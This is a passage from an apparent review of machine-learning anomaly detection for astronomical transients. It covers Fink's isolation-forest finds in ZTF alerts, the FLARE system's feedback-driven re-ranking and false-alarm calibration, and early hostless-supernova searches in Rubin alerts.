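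### From a flagged alert to a classification

On the broker Fink, an isolation forest has ranked ZTF alerts since 25 January 2023 and sends the ten strangest each night to astronomers through Slack and Telegram. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) reports the first year's results. Ten a night would amount to up to 3,650 notifications, some of them about the same objects. These led to 33 supernova candidates, 30 of them previously unreported, and nine new dwarf novae, two of them with uncertain classifications.

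The forest flagged most of the supernovae because of a flaw in the reference images. In 29 of the 33 cases, ZTF had taken its template while the supernova was shining. Once the explosion faded, subtracting the template left a nearly constant negative signal, which the forest ranked as very unusual. The team counts these objects among its discoveries but also lists "flat" supernovae among the contaminants. They had disappeared long before anyone noticed them, so nobody could take a spectrum. The team classified all 33 by fitting model light curves, which gave 20 Type Ia and 13 core-collapse supernovae, and warns that these types are tentative.

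The team could study objects more closely if they were still active. One of the first night's alerts came from a star that had brightened by 7.6 magnitudes. An observer had reported an earlier outburst three weeks before. The team took 46 spectra over five nights with a 2.5-metre telescope and one more with the 11-metre Southern African Large Telescope. The spectra showed helium where most cataclysmic variables show hydrogen. The star was only the third reliably classified member of a rare group of helium-rich dwarf novae with very large outbursts.

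SN 2023mtp came closest to being something new. About two and a half months before the main explosion, it brightened to absolute magnitude −16.3, far brighter than the usual precursors of Type IIn supernovae, which peak between −11.5 and −15. Its four spectra variously matched templates of Type IIb, IIP and IIn supernovae, but no single template fitted all four. None of 228,016 computed explosion models reproduced its light curve. The team thinks it could be a Type IIn supernova, so it may be an extreme member of a known class.

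Follow-up can also overturn an astronomer's first impression. The team initially took another flagged star for a young star in a years-long eruption, because it had brightened by about a magnitude and stayed bright for almost four years. Infrared data then showed the star brightening whenever it faded in visible light, which suggests moving dust around it. Spectra taken in March 2025, more than a year after the alert, supported classifying it as a young star dimmed by clumps in its disc.

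The inspections of anomaly candidates also exposed wrong labels in public databases for objects of known types. An automatic system had classified AT 2018eup as a cataclysmic variable, but its light curve was that of a Type Ia supernova. An automatic report listed AT 2023lwt as a possible supernova, but its light curve clearly pointed to a cataclysmic variable.

Other alerts came from asteroids and from nearby stars that move quickly across the sky. A fast-moving star is no longer where the template shows it, so it causes a new alert on every visit. The module now requires at least four measurements in each filter, which removes most asteroids because they typically produce only one detection at any position.

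### When reviewers disagree

Fink also lets subscribers vote on its anomalies with a thumbs up or down. By 27 January 2026, 31 volunteers had cast 789 votes on alerts in the r filter and 744 in g. The team used the votes to retrain the forest with Active Anomaly Discovery, an algorithm from *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017). It keeps the trees but changes how much each branch point contributes to an object's score.

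The volunteers agreed that eclipsing binaries were uninteresting, and after retraining, most of these binaries dropped out of the top ranks. The test used only binaries that the volunteers had voted on, so it shows that the forest learned from their votes but not how well it ranks binaries they had not voted on.

The experts disagreed about most other classes. Dwarf novae were the most common class both among the alerts they voted anomalous and among those they voted ordinary. A forest trained on both sets of answers gets contradictory labels for the same kind of star. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues plan to train a separate model for each expert.

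### FLARE's simulated review

The searches of real surveys cannot show how many interesting objects the reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Sasli and colleagues therefore simulated a review in which they knew what every object was. They mixed the 53 transients from families outside FLARE's taxonomy with 1,575 test objects from its six known classes.

The simulated reviewer starts with the blind ranking and inspects the top 20 objects. The program receives their true labels and fits a formula that weights the anomaly scores to separate novel objects from known ones. It reranks the remaining objects with this formula, and the reviewer inspects the next 20. The table gives the share of the 53 novel objects found.

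| Objects inspected | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking by one score | 9% | 19% | 26% | 32% | 42% |
| Fixed ranking by the average of 14 scores | 15% | 21% | 34% | 51% | 66% |
| Re-ranking after every 20 objects | 15% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 83% |

After 100 inspections, the reviewer had found about 32 of the novel objects with re-ranking and 18 with the fixed ranking. Random selection would have found about three. The fixed ranking needed 183 inspections to find about 32. Most of the early finds were novae, because the sample contained 37 of them and the program soon had enough examples to learn what they look like. It found the smaller families more slowly.

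The simulation assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. A real astronomer may need a spectrum to identify an object, so Sasli and colleagues caution that cutting inspections by 45% is not the same as cutting telescope time by 45%. Novel objects made up 3.3% of the sample, far more than in a raw alert stream. In a raw stream, the first 100 inspections could easily include no novel objects, leaving the program with only negative examples to learn from.

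A second run used the denser measurements from the Fritz platform, with 78 novel objects among 1,960. Re-ranking found 42% of the novel objects after 100 inspections and 71% after 250, compared with 37% and 55% for the fixed ranking. The advantage after 250 inspections was about the same as in the first run, but the advantage after 100 was 5 percentage points instead of 26, so the benefit of feedback early in a search depends strongly on the data.

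### What to do with eleven confirmed examples

Reviewers can use the first few confirmed members of a new class in several ways. Sasli and colleagues compared three, testing them first on tidal disruption events. They trained FLARE without this class, treated 11 of the 68 events as newly confirmed and hid the other 57 among the test objects.

The first option was to fit weights for the 14 anomaly scores, as in the simulated review. The second was to train a small extra model on the features themselves, without changing the classifier. The third was to add tidal disruption events to the taxonomy as a seventh class and retrain. The team repeated the comparison with 11 confirmed novae and 26 hidden ones. The table shows the share of hidden objects detected, at false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 1.4%.

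| Use of the confirmed objects | Tidal disruption events | Novae |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score only) | 61% | 12% |
| Weights for the anomaly scores | 57% | 35% |
| Small model trained on the features | 68% | 82% |
| Retraining with a new class | 85% | 83% |

With the same 11 events, retraining detected 85% of the hidden tidal disruption events, while the weighted scores detected only 57%. Even with five events, retraining detected 79%. This is probably because an anomaly score measures how far an object is from the known classes but not in which direction. A nova and a tidal disruption event could have the same 14 scores, but their features would still differ, because the nova has no host galaxy and the tidal disruption event is at the centre of one.

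For novae, the small model did as well as full retraining. Individual features directly capture the properties that distinguish novae, such as the lack of a host galaxy, so a simple formula is enough. The result for novae is also more realistic than the one for tidal disruption events, because the latter are a deleted class.

Learning from one family can make a detector worse at finding others. When the team fitted the weights to the 11 tidal disruption events, detection of the 53 objects from outside the taxonomy fell from 19% to 7%, or from about ten objects to four. The formula had apparently become specialized for tidal disruption events. Using a handful of confirmed objects from several families improved detection for four of the five families tested.

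Weights fitted to a mixed set of examples also helped on new data. Sasli and colleagues fitted the weights using 50 objects from outside the taxonomy and applied them to 28 others that came only from Fritz. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the weighted scores detected 17 of the 28, while the blind average detected 11. All six extra detections were novae. FLARE now uses these weights to order objects for reviewers, but its alarm still relies on the blind average, which no particular family has influenced.

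Retraining needs more examples for some families than for others. In a separate test, FLARE needed about six examples to reach an 80% detection rate for tidal disruption events and about 16 for novae. Tidal disruption events already occupy their own region of the feature space, whereas novae are spread over the regions of several known classes.

The rarest families had fewer known examples than that. For luminous blue variables, luminous red novae, intermediate-luminosity red transients and calcium-rich transients, the team retrained FLARE on all but one known member of a family and tested it on the one left out. FLARE detected one of the 16 events left out. Each retraining used two to five examples, fewer than even the tidal disruption events needed, so the result does not show that FLARE would still miss these families with more examples.

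Searching for objects similar to the first confirmed member of a family did not solve the shortage of confirmed examples. On average, about seven of the 20 objects most similar to a nova were also novae. For a luminous blue variable, a luminous red nova or a calcium-rich transient, none of the 20 belonged to the same family. Reviewers would therefore have to find the first several members of these last three families one at a time.

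### Counting false alarms per week

Because FLARE reanalyses each object as new measurements arrive, a false-alarm rate of 1% per analysis meant that about 10% of known objects triggered the alarm at least once within 100 days. Astronomers save about 48 new objects a week to Fritz, so reviewers would receive about five false alarms a week.

Sasli and colleagues therefore calibrated the alarm by how often it goes off in a given time, as physicists do for gravitational-wave signals. For each object, the program finds the most unusual result so far in the object's history. It compares this with the most unusual results that known objects had produced after the same number of analyses. If m of N known objects look at least as strange over their whole histories, the false-alarm rate is

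rate = 6.8 per day × (m + 1) / (N + 1).

Of 1,882 known objects, 12 were at least as strange as the gamma-ray burst ZTF26abzxgsr. Ordinary objects would therefore cause an alarm this strong at a rate of 6.8 × 13 / 1,883 = 0.047 per day, or about once every 21 days.

The team set three thresholds, for one false alarm per week, per month and per quarter, and tested them on known objects that had not been used to set them.

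| Intended rate | Known objects flagged, of 1,882 | Actual time between false alarms | Novel objects flagged, of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 39 | 7 days | 27 |
| One a month | 14 | 20 days | 13 |
| One a quarter | 11 | 25 days | 4 |

The weekly threshold, which FLARE uses to send objects to experts, worked as intended. The quarterly threshold produced false alarms more than three times as often as planned. It should have flagged only about three of the 1,882 known objects, and the team could not place the threshold accurately with so few objects in the extreme tail.

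Novel objects make up 0.5% of all the confirmed transients that FLARE is based on. If they made up the same share of the 48 objects saved each week, one would arrive about every four weeks. An alarm that caught 35% of them would find one about every 12 weeks, with around 12 false alarms in the same period. A reviewer could manage that, but the workload depends on how many objects astronomers save. With ten times as many, the same threshold would produce ten false alarms a week.

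### First results from Rubin's own alerts

Fink has also begun searching Rubin's alerts for supernovae without a visible host galaxy. Such a supernova may have exploded far outside any galaxy, or its host may be too faint to see. According to *Hostless extragalactic transients in Fink* (2026), the program examines a small image around each alert, about six arcseconds across, and compares the alert's position with Gaia's catalogue.

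The search found three candidates in the first Rubin alerts, and the team reported them to the international register of transients. Spectra later showed that two of them, SN 2026ejf and SN 2025altn, were superluminous supernovae without hydrogen. This result is plausible for such a search because superluminous supernovae tend to have faint host galaxies, which in FLARE's sample were about two magnitudes fainter than average. Both objects belong to a known class, and three candidates are too few to estimate how often the search succeeds. The small images can also cause mistakes, because a host galaxy a few arcseconds away may lie outside the frame.

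General anomaly detectors need more preparation before they can use Rubin data. Iskandarli and colleagues found that a few thousand well-chosen objects were enough to train their autoencoders for ZTF. They expect to find more top-priority candidates with Rubin, but only after building a new training set from its early alerts, preferably with classifications from spectra.
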